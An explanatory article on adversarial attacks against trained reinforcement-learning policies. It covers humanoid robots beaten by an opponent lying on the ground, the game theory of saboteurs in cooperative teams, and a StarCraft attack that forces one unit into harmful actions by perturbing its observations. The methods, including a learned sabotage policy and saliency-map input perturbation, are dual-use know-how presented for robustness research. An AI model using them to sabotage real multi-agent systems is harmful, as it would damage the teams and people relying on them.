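# Adversarial agents that attack cooperative teams and control policies

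## What does it mean to attack an AI system through another agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network. Engineers have built policies this way for board games, video games, simulated robots and simulated cars. Many of the places where people would like to use them, such as roads and financial markets, contain other agents, some of which may gain if the policy fails.

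An attacker trains an adversarial policy to make a victim fail. The policy acts in the environment it shares with the victim, without altering the victim's inputs or weights. The victim is the agent or team whose policy stays fixed while the attacker learns. The attacker might be another driver on the road or one of the robots in a team.

### Games and rewards

With one agent, the standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

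A Markov game extends this to several agents. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write the two-player version as

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

where $\alpha$ stands for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim. $S$ is the set of states, and each player has its own set of actions. The transition function $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the probabilities of the next state, which now depend on what both players do. So do the two reward functions. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$. Chess is an example. In a general-sum game the rewards need not be opposed, and both players can gain or both can lose. Two cars at a junction are in a general-sum game, since neither driver profits from a crash.

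### Teams that share one reward

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together to maximise a single team reward. The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes a Dec-POMDP as having a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. The transition function depends on the agents' joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and a single reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the whole team the same reward. The problem is hard because the observation function shows each agent only part of the state.

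Since no agent sees the true state, each one does better by remembering what it has seen and done. Agent $i$ therefore has a local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which gives the probability of each action after its own history $h_i$ of actions and observations. The local policies together make up the joint policy:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

That product doesn't let one agent see another's history. If a teammate starts to behave oddly, the others can react only to what they observe themselves.

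The best joint policy can be found exactly only for very small problems, so practical methods approximate it. According to Amato, an agent with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations has $|A|^{(|O|^H - 1)/(|O| - 1)}$ deterministic policies over $H$ steps. Two agents with two actions and two observations each have 16,384 joint policies over three steps, and over a billion over four.

Most of these methods train the team together, but after training each agent acts using only its own history. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and the full state. QMIX and MAPPO are two standard algorithms of this kind, and most of the victims in research on attacks against teams are trained with one of them.

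*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, a method that trains a team of agents using action values. An action value, written $Q$, scores an action by the future reward it should lead to. Each agent has a network that computes $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ from its own history, and a mixing network combines these scores into one estimate for the team, $Q_{tot}$. QMIX keeps the mixing network's weights non-negative to ensure that $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i \ge 0$, which means that raising any agent's score can never lower the team's. If every agent picks the action with its own highest score, the team therefore gets the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$ without searching through all the combinations. Training shrinks the squared gap between $Q_{tot}$ and the target $r + \gamma \max Q_{tot}'$, which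 is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best joint action at the next step. After training, the mixing network can be discarded because the agents need only their own networks to act. Because of the constraint, QMIX cannot accurately represent some team problems, particularly those where an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at the same moment.

MAPPO instead adjusts the policy directly. It adapts Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used single-agent algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, train two separate networks. The policy network maps an agent's local observation to its action. The value network predicts how much reward is still to come, and the algorithm compares the results of actions with this baseline, which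 makes the updates less noisy. The value network is used only during training, so it can take in global information that no agent will have later. Agents of the same kind usually share both networks, so a team of five may consist of five copies of a single policy, each receiving different observations.

### The StarCraft benchmark

Researchers usually test such teams, and the attacks on them, in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, which is built on the video game StarCraft II. SMAC leaves out the game's economy and construction and keeps only the skirmishes. Each unit of a small army is a separate learning agent, and the game's scripted AI commands the enemy army.

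A unit sees a circle of radius 9 around itself. It receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type of every living ally and enemy inside the circle, along with the allies' last actions and some information about the terrain. A teammate outside the circle looks the same as a dead one. At each step, a living unit can move in one of four directions, attack an enemy within its shooting range of 6, or stop, while a dead unit does nothing. Healing units heal instead of attacking.

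Maps are named after their units. On 2s3z, which is common in the literature on attacks, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range and are especially effective against Stalkers. *QMIX* (2018), the first paper on that algorithm, describes the tactic its team learned on this map: the allied Zealots block the enemy Zealots while the Stalkers fire from safety, and then the whole team attacks the enemy Stalkers. This teamwork depends on every unit keeping its place.

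Win rate and team reward both measure the team's success. The win rate is the share of games in which the team destroys every enemy before time runs out; a timeout counts as a defeat. In *QMIX*, the team earns points equal to the damage it deals, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for killing all opponents, and the total is rescaled so that the maximum per game is 20. A losing team still earns points for damage and kills, so an attack can push the win rate to zero while the reward stays well above zero.

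Yu and colleagues report that undisturbed teams on 2s3z reach median win rates of 100% with MAPPO and 95.3% with QMIX. These results are less impressive because a team can win on this map without seeing its allies or enemies. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained MAPPO policies that received only the agent's identity and the current time step. On 2s3z, these policies won about as often as policies with normal sight. A memorised sequence of moves is enough there because the armies start in the same positions each time and the fight unfolds in nearly the same way. This approach failed on every map of SMACv2, a successor benchmark that varies the units and their starting positions from game to game.

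This makes the results of any attack on 2s3z harder to interpret. A team that can win from memory has had little reason to learn what to do when a teammate behaves unexpectedly, and a hostile teammate behaves very differently from a cooperative one. Some of the damage may therefore come from the narrowness of the map rather than from cooperation itself.

### Why a frozen victim makes an ordinary learning problem

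Training an attacker doesn't require a special theory of conflict if the victim has stopped learning. For the attacker, a victim with a fixed policy is part of the environment and responds to the attacker's actions according to some rule, much as a ball responds to a kick.

Gleave and colleagues make this exact. Let $\pi_\nu$ be the victim's fixed policy. The two-player game $M$ then collapses into a Markov decision process for the attacker alone,

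$$M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha),$$

with

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

The victim's action $a_\nu$ still appears on the right-hand side, but the attacker no longer has to treat it as an opponent's choice. It is a random draw from a fixed distribution, like the roll of a die. Averaging over that draw gives the transition probabilities that the attacker actually faces:

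$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

Any algorithm that can train a single agent can now train the attacker. Gleave and colleagues assume only that the attacker can play against the victim any number of times and observe the results, so it does not need the victim's weights. The attacker has to learn by trial and error because its transition function $T_\alpha$ depends on the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$, which it is not given, even if it has the exact rules of the game.

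The same step works for a team. Suppose an attacker controls agent $i$ while the teammates keep their trained policies. Then

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \Big( \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j) \Big)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the others, and the attacker's reward is the team reward with its sign flipped, $-R$. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this formulation for their attack on a StarCraft team, and it fits just as well a car that learns to make the car behind it crash. There is one wrinkle. The teammates' policies depend on their histories $h_j$, so the state of the reduced problem has to include those histories, and the attacker generally cannot see them. It faces a partially observable problem, which is harder but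 still has only one learner in it.

The ideal solution to the reduced problem is a best response to the victim, meaning the policy that does as well as possible against the victim's known, fixed behaviour. Reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find it. A successful attack therefore shows that the victim's worst case is at least as bad as the attack's result, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the victim is robust, since a better attacker may exist.

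This approach assumes that the victim does not learn during the attack. If it did, the attacker's environment would change and the reduction would no longer hold. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption on practical grounds, since the standard practice for safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing the model avoids new faults from retraining, but it also gives the attacker a fixed policy to attack.

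### The humanoid contests of 2019

Gleave and colleagues tested the idea in zero-sum games between simulated robots. Their victims were already trained policies from an earlier OpenAI project. Those policies had learned by self-play, each training against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The attackers trained with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victims' training, and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training one attacker took around eight hours on four processor cores.

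The clearest result comes from a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker, itself a product of self-play, won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86%, and it never stood up. It dropped to the ground and lay there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. (The 86% belongs to the best of five training runs, against the only runner available for this game, so it shows what can happen and is no estimate of how often it would.)

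To find out why a robot would fall over at the sight of another robot lying down, the researchers replaced the part of the runner's input that gives the opponent's position with a constant, typical starting value, and changed nothing else. The masked runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but the same mask hurt it against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary therefore won through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

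The researchers tested whether the runner lost simply because it had never met an opponent on the ground and any strange behaviour would have thrown it. They tried two other opponents, one that moved at random and one that went limp, and neither won even 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. In a penalty shoot-out called Kick and Defend, however, such opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time against some victims, so strangeness alone accounts for a good part of the effect there. Activity inside the victims' networks is consistent with the adversary doing more than behaving strangely, since it differed more from normal play against the adversary than against the random opponent.

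The attack had limits. In a sumo contest between humanoids, a player who falls loses, so the adversary could not lie down and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. The attack did much worse when four-legged "ants" replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues link this to the number of dimensions of the victim's input that the adversary controls, which is 24 for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. They may be right, but ants are also harder to topple because they have four legs, and a comparison of only two bodies isn't enough to tell which difference explains the result.

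The results undermine the idea that a policy has a single level of skill. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) compares them to rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats the ordinary runner but loses to the masked runner, which does worse than the ordinary runner against a normal blocker. Self-play relies on the assumption that a policy that keeps beating its predecessors is getting better in general. These runners had done that for hundreds of millions of steps and could still lose to an opponent that a person could easily step around.

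The researchers also trained the runner further against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. A runner that trained against the adversary alone lost its skill against a normal blocker. Mixing in normal games largely prevented this, although the normal blocker then won 57% of games, roughly ten percentage points more than before retraining. But when the researchers ran the attack again from the start, it found new adversaries that beat the retrained runners at least as often as the old one had beaten the original. These new adversaries won by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave takes the change of method as a sign that the retrained runner is meaningfully more robust, since tripping the runner at least physically obstructs it.

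### Acting, corrupting inputs, tampering with training

Most attacks on learned policies before 2019 needed a different kind of access. The best-known kind corrupts what the agent observes. The attacker computes a small change to the input, often too slight for a person to notice in an image, that makes the network choose a bad action. The attacker must be able to alter the victim's sensor data and, in the usual versions, must also know the network's weights or have a good copy of the network. Gleave points out that people rarely have such access. Other drivers, for example, can influence what a car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. An attacker who works through another agent only needs to control a participant in the environment and use the actions available to any participant.

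Tampering with training also differs from using an adversarial policy. The attacker interferes with the experience from which the victim learns, so the victim's policy is already faulty when training ends. An attacker who uses an adversarial policy leaves that training alone and looks for faults that remain after normal training. A developer can therefore test a finished policy by running the same kind of attack before anyone else does.

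Controlling an agent and corrupting its observations are less distinct attacks when the agent belongs to a team. Lin and colleagues combined them by first learning which actions by one unit would hurt its team most, then altering that unit's observations so that its own unmodified network chose those actions. The two attacks look much alike to the teammates, because in both cases one member starts acting against the team. A compromised agent is a team member whose actions or observations an attacker controls while its teammates keep their original policies.

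## Why does a successful attack prove less when the game is not zero-sum?

A blocker lying on the ground beat the runner in 86% of games. This was strong evidence of a fault in the runner's policy because the game was zero-sum, and in such a game a sound policy can guarantee itself a minimum result against every opponent. A sound teammate or driver can guarantee much less, because its results depend on other agents doing their part. The same drop in reward is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in its policy.

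### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value $v$. Let $U(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's expected reward when the victim plays $\pi_\nu$ and the attacker plays $\pi_\alpha$, and let both policies include random choices. Then

$$\max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} U(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) = \min_{\pi_\alpha} \max_{\pi_\nu} U(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) = v.$$

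On the left, the victim commits to a policy first and the attacker replies with the policy that hurts it most. In the middle expression, the attacker commits first. By the theorem, the order makes no difference. A victim that plays the policy on the left gets at least $v$ on average against any opponent, even one that knows its policy exactly. When both players use such policies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which in any game means that no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Gleave concludes that an adversary in a zero-sum game cannot exploit a victim that plays its part of an equilibrium.

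Matching pennies is a simple zero-sum example. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If Even shows heads with probability $p$ and Odd with probability $q$, Even's expected gain is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. At $p = 1/2$ this is zero whatever Odd does, so the value of the game is zero. If Even shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who learns this will always show tails, and Even will lose an average of 0.2 pennies a round. An average loss of that size over many rounds proves that Even's policy is flawed, regardless of who the opponent was or whether it played sensibly.

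The value of a more complicated game is usually unknown, so in practice a successful attack is weaker evidence that the victim is flawed. Gleave and colleagues could not say what share of games a perfect runner would win. They concluded only that the runner and its normal blocker were not in equilibrium, since at an equilibrium no other blocker could do better against that runner. The runner could still have been sound and the normal blocker weak, but the masked runner's success against the same adversary makes that hard to believe.

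*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states that the guarantee makes two-player zero-sum games easy to analyse, but that such games are rare. Most real interactions involve more than two parties or interests that partly coincide.

### Two carriers

Suppose two robots share a reward for moving boxes. A large box earns 10 if both robots lift it and nothing if only one does. An honest robot can instead carry a small box alone, which earns 4 whatever its partner does.

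| Honest robot's choice | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the large box | 10 | 0 |
| Carry the small box | 4 | 4 |

The best policy for the team is to lift the large box, which earns a reward of 10. If an attacker takes over one robot and makes it refuse, the reward falls to 0, a 100% loss. But once its partner refuses, the honest robot can earn at most 4 under any policy. Six of the ten points were therefore unavoidable losses, and the honest robot lost the other four because it kept trying to lift a box it could not move alone.

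A designer could make the honest robot always carry the small box. That policy earns 4 with any partner, which is the maximum on the left-hand side of von Neumann's equation, but it earns 6 points less than lifting when the partner is honest. If the partner refuses with probability $p$, lifting earns $10(1-p)$ on average, so the small box is the better choice only when $p$ exceeds 60%. For a team that an attacker compromises once in a thousand runs, lifting earns 9.99 on average and the safe policy earns 4, so lifting is the right policy to deploy even though an attack can reduce its score to zero.

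Matching pennies has no such conflict. A competent opponent is already trying to make Even lose, so Even gives up nothing against it by playing the safe policy. The safe carrier, by contrast, prepares for a partner quite unlike its usual one.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same contrast with two small game trees. In the zero-sum tree, the AI assumes the human will choose what is worst for it, and picks a branch where it expects 3 points. The human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the tree with a shared payoff, the AI assumes the human will cooperate, and picks the branch that leads to 8. The human makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest payoff available. An opponent's mistakes can only help a player who has planned for the worst, but a player who relies on a partner to cooperate is hurt when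 the partner makes mistakes.

Computer scientists who study faulty networks had met this problem earlier. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a group of agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is an equilibrium, and no coalition can gain by leaving, but a single agent that leaves anyway reduces the payoff of everyone who stays to 0. Halpern calls a set of strategies $t$-immune if no group of up to $t$ players can make any other player worse off by deviating. Everyone staying is not even 1-immune. Everyone leaving is immune, but each agent then gets only 1. Halpern also notes that some games have no equilibrium with this kind of protection, so a designer cannot assume that more training will find one.

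### Splitting the loss in two

The carriers' arithmetic works for any attack on a cooperating policy. Let $V(\pi, h)$ be the reward that the victim's policy $\pi$ earns with an honest partner $h$, and $V(\pi, \rho)$ the reward it earns with an attacker $\rho$. Adding and subtracting the value of a best response to the attacker gives

$$V(\pi,h) - V(\pi,\rho) = \underbrace{\Big[V(\pi,h) - \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\rho)\Big]}_{\text{unavoidable loss}} + \underbrace{\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\rho) - V(\pi,\rho)\Big]}_{\text{avoidable loss}}.$$

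For the carriers, this is $10 - 0 = (10 - 4) + (4 - 0)$. Researchers call the avoidable loss regret. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for an agent that meets an unfamiliar teammate. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) uses the same difference to score teams that contain a compromised agent.

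Researchers can estimate the avoidable loss by reversing the roles of the original attack, freezing the attacker and training a new policy against it. This is again an ordinary learning problem. They can run the same test on a StarCraft team with a traitor in it. If the training does not find a true best response, the estimate will be too low.

Carroll and colleagues ran a test of this kind without an attacker. They trained pairs of agents to cook and serve soup in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, then replaced one member of each pair with a model of a human player built from recorded games. The reward fell sharply. For comparison, they trained another agent directly with the human model. This agent earned less than the original pairs had earned together because the human model was an imperfect cook, so part of the drop was unavoidable. But it earned much more than the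 original agents did with the human model, so much of the drop came from the original agents' inability to adjust.

Splitting the loss into avoidable and unavoidable parts also shows how unusual the humanoid result was. The runner won 53% of games against its normal blocker and 14% against the adversary, a loss of 39 percentage points. The masked runner won 99% against that adversary, so the avoidable loss was at least 85 points. The unavoidable loss was therefore −46 points or lower, because the adversary was a far easier opponent than the normal blocker for any runner that ignored it. By contrast, a saboteur inside a team reduces what even the best response can earn.

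### What a saboteur's success measures

The idea of rewarding an attacker only for avoidable loss comes from work on generating practice tasks. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one program to build mazes and another to solve them. A builder rewarded when the solver fails will wall off the goal. They therefore added a second solver and rewarded the builder with the difference between the two solvers' scores. The builder then gets no reward for a maze that neither can solve, and has to look for mazes that one solver can solve and the other cannot.

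A hostile teammate can also make the goal impossible to reach. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects attack results in a two-player game where the players earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour and neither can see the other's position. The researchers trained victims in seven ways and attacked each with an ordinary adversarial policy. All seven victims scored zero, whether they were good or bad at the game, because the attacker collected no coins and so made a match impossible.

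They then restricted the attacker to behaviour that would be a best response to at least one possible partner, and rewarded it for finding partners with whom another agent did well and the victim did not. The victims now came apart. One that had learned by self-play, and had earned 0.98 in training, fell to 0.16. Another had trained against partners chosen to expose its avoidable losses. It had earned 0.93 in training and still earned 0.84 under attack. The ordinary attack had given both the same score. (Players who cannot see each other have little chance to adapt, so the exact figures may not carry over to teams whose members can.)

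The restricted attack also exposed a serious fault in a self-play policy for *Overcooked*. In a cramped kitchen, the policy earned 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the attacker. It relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise, and the attacker went anticlockwise. Moving that way is not sabotage, and a partner who did so could work well with someone who made room. A result like this does count against the victim, because a competent partner might happen to behave the same way.

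Avoidable loss is an imperfect measure of fault, however, because it compares the victim with a policy that knows in advance who its partner is. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads half the time earns nothing on average against an opponent who always shows tails, while a best response earns a penny a round. The player's avoidable loss is therefore a penny a round, even though its policy is an equilibrium policy. Wang and colleagues give a cooperative example, in which two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible teammate always fetches the first object, and another always fetches the second. An agent that must choose before seeing what its teammate does will have some avoidable loss against at least one of them.

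An attacker can also inflate the avoidable loss. For example, a carrier might help lift the large box only if its partner first circles the box three times. The best response to this carrier earns 10, so a robot that tries to lift without circling has an avoidable loss of 10 by the formula, even though no sensible designer would have trained it to circle. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that a teammate can behave well in the situations its ideal partner would reach and badly in the ones the victim reaches. They therefore require the teammate to be competent in every situation that comes up during training.

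With the carriers, too, no single choice removes the avoidable loss with both kinds of partner. Lifting has an avoidable loss of 4 with a refuser, and taking the small box has one of 6 with an honest partner. Dennis and colleagues connect their work to three old rules for choosing when the odds are unknown, which give different answers here. Laplace's rule treats both kinds of partner as equally likely and favours lifting, which averages 5 against 4 for the small box. Wald's rule maximises the worst outcome and favours the small box. Savage's rule minimises the largest avoidable loss, which means lifting 60% of the time and limits that loss to 2.4 with either partner. A designer who has some idea of the odds can instead weight each loss by its probability, as Kazari and Dán do. Lifting then has the smaller expected loss when the chance of a refuser is below 60%, the same threshold as before.

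Robots that work together for longer have a better option. With ten boxes of each size to move, an honest robot could try the large box once and switch to small ones for good if its partner refused to help. It would earn 100 points with an honest partner and 36 with one that always refused, just 4 short of the 40 that a best response would earn. A cleverer traitor could still exploit this policy by helping until the robot trusted it and then betraying it.

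### A contest the team never trained for

A traitor that minimises the team reward turns a cooperative game into a zero-sum contest against its teammates. This resembles the humanoid games, except that the runner had trained against opponents trying to beat it and a cooperative team has not. Lauffer and colleagues point out that self-play tends to repair weaknesses in a zero-sum game, because each player gains by finding the other's. When the reward is shared, each player gains by avoiding its partner's weaknesses, so self-play leaves them in place.

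In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) expect victims from zero-sum games to be harder to exploit, for a related reason. In a positive-sum game, where cooperation can leave all the players better off, a policy may have learned to cooperate in ways that an attacker can use. They did not test this argument, because they changed the scoring of both their games to make them zero-sum. In one of these, a pushing game, the standard attack failed until they added a channel for the players to send each other messages. The argument is plausible, and the results from *Overcooked* fit it, but these experiments don't show how much easier a cooperative victim is to exploit. Part of the difference would be unavoidable, because an agent that gains more from its partners also loses more when one of them turns against it.

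Even after a traitor has split the team into two sides, von Neumann's guarantee generally does not hold if the team's members act separately, as *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) notes. In a three-player version of matching pennies, two honest players and a traitor each choose heads or tails in secret, and the team earns 1 if all three coins match and 0 otherwise. If the honest players choose independently, the most they can guarantee is 1/4 on average, by each showing heads half the time. If the traitor has to commit first, its best policy is also an even split, and the honest players can then agree on heads and earn 1/2 on average. Game theorists call this difference, which depends on who commits first, a duality gap. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes such gaps as a general feature of these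 games.

The honest players could close the gap if they shared a secret coin toss and both followed it, which would guarantee them 1/2. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) states that, with enough communication, a team can secure as much as a single player who controlled all its members. Teams trained with QMIX or MAPPO normally lack such communication, since each unit acts on its own history. It is therefore fair to compare their results with the best that separate agents could do against the traitor, rather than with what a single player controlling the whole army could do. The best result for separate agents is usually harder to compute.

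Driving raises the same difficulty, even though drivers are not a formal team. Gleave and colleagues restricted their attacks to zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game like driving. A driver who crosses a junction on a green light relies on others to stop at the red. Someone who wants a crash can exploit that reliance, and a driver who refused to rely on anyone would have to stop at every green light. A crash alone therefore doesn't show that a careful driver could have avoided it.

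### Is every large loss a weakness worth fixing?

This argument may seem irrelevant to someone who has to deploy a team. If one hacked robot can halt a warehouse, the owner has a problem even if no policy would have done much better. Total loss is also easier to measure, since it doesn't require a second round of training to find a best response. And a real attacker will not limit itself to behaviour that makes sense for a hypothetical partner.

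A large total loss is a good reason to ask how an attacker could gain control of a robot and what else might limit the damage. It is a poor reason to retrain the other robots, because retraining can recover only the avoidable part of the loss and may reduce performance by more than it recovers. Kazari and Dán observe that teams trained against a worst-case traitor typically do worse when every member is honest. Training against a pure saboteur can also fail outright. Wang and colleagues explain that when a teammate guarantees a low score whatever the learner does, the learner gets little information about how to cooperate with anyone.

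Whether a loss is unavoidable also depends on the task, which a designer may be able to change. Suppose the warehouse owner adds a third robot that can replace either carrier at the large box. If one partner refuses to lift, the best response is now to call the spare robot and earn 10, so the 6 points that were unavoidably lost before can be recovered. An honest robot that kept tugging at the box beside its idle partner would still earn nothing, but it could now have avoided the entire 10-point loss by responding better.

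## How much can one compromised member cost a StarCraft team?

Lin and colleagues cut a team's win rate on the StarCraft map 2s3z from almost 100% to zero by compromising a single Stalker, one of the team's five units. This is more surprising than the pair of carriers failing completely when one refused, because each carrier made up half of its team.

The team had been trained with QMIX, and the attacker could alter only what the Stalker observed. The attacker first identified the most harmful actions, then altered the Stalker's observations to make it choose them.

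### Finding the most harmful actions

An attacker may have a shortcut for the first step against a QMIX team, because each unit already has a network that scores its actions. The attacker could pick the action with the lowest score, which Lin and colleagues call the locally worst action. They also tried passing each score through the mixing network and picking the action with the lowest estimate for the whole team. The two rules should nearly always pick the same action, because in QMIX a higher score for one unit can never lower the team's estimate, and their results were almost identical.

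Such scores are a poor guide to sabotage, however. QMIX learns them on the assumption that every unit will pick its best action from the next step on. A low score therefore marks a move that would be bad if good play followed it, while a saboteur wants a whole game of bad moves that add up. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy for the Stalker with the objective

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

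where $a_t$ is the Stalker's action, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the attacker's policy, and $R$ is the team reward. Since the fixed teammates again count as part of the environment, the researchers could solve this problem with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard single-agent algorithm that learns action values. This step does not require the weights of anyone's network.

The learned policy sometimes asks for an action that the second step cannot deliver. If the Stalker's own network scores an action far below its favourite, even a large change to its observations may not put that action on top. A second version of the training adds a penalty for such requests:

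$$L = \sum_t \Big[\big(y_t - Q_{adv}(o_t, a_t)\big)^2 + \lambda\, d_t^2\Big], \qquad y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q_{adv}(o_{t+1}, a).$$

The first term is the usual DQN error, the gap between the predicted value of an action and the target $y_t$, where $r_t$ is the attacker's reward. The second term contains $d_t$, the difference between the Stalker's score for its highest-scoring action and its score for the action the attacker selects for it. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty, which teaches the attacker to select low-scoring actions only when they do a lot of damage.

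### Making the Stalker choose them

The Stalker's observation consists of 96 numbers, called features, each between −1 and 1. To force a particular action, the attacker must work out how each feature affects the score of each action. Lin and colleagues calculated this from the weights of the Stalker's network, so their second step requires far more access than the first. They suggest that an attacker without the weights could estimate the effects from many queries, or train a copy of the network and attack that, but they tested neither method.

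The best-known way to alter an input is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every feature slightly in the direction that makes the network err. When the attacker used FGSM to push the Stalker away from its best action, the team still won 28.7% of games, far more than when the Stalker acted at random. A wrong action does little harm to the team at an unimportant moment. A repeated version of FGSM that pushed the Stalker toward the locally worst action lowered the win rate to 7.33%.

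The researchers had more success with an older technique, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the features that matter most for the desired action. Ideally, it finds a feature that raises that action's score and lowers the others, but single features rarely do both in StarCraft. For example, a healthy Stalker improves the team's prospects whatever it does next, so raising the health feature tends to raise every action's score.

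Changing two features at once avoids this problem. Suppose that raising one feature adds 3 to the score of the desired action and 2 to the combined score of the others, while raising a second feature subtracts 1 from the desired action and 4 from the others. Each change alone moves both scores in the same direction, but together they add 2 to the desired action and subtract 2 from the others. The attack searches for the pair of features that most strongly raises the desired action's score while lowering the others, shifts both features, and repeats until the Stalker's network selects the desired action.

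No fixed size of shift worked well, and larger shifts did not always work better than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because the scores change steeply and unevenly, so a direction that helps near the original observation can be wrong further away. Their final method tries small shifts first at every time step, and larger ones only if those fail.

With the smallest fixed shift, the team won 83% of games when the attacker aimed for the actions chosen by the learned policy, but only 2% when it aimed for the locally worst actions. This is odd because the locally worst action has the lowest score by definition, so it should be the hardest to force. Perhaps failed attempts to force it still pushed the Stalker into other bad moves. With the variable shift, the team won 0% of games for every kind of target.

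The best version changed the observation by an average of 8.33 in L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all 96 features. That would be enough to move four features across their full range, so it is a larger change than the faint pixel noise used against image classifiers. The method also treated every feature as continuous, though some, such as a unit's type, can take only a few values. The researchers saw no major difference when they repeated the test and changed only the continuous features.

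### Random play already loses

To see how much the choice of actions mattered, Lin and colleagues also controlled the Stalker directly rather than through its observations. They ran 500 games for each way of choosing its actions.

| How the Stalker's actions were chosen | Team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest estimate from the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.41% |
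| Locally worst | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Learned policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned policy with penalty | 9.35 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the undisturbed win rate as 98.9%, slightly below the figure in its results. The observation attack lowered the reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as direct control by the same policy, which lowered it by 10.65.

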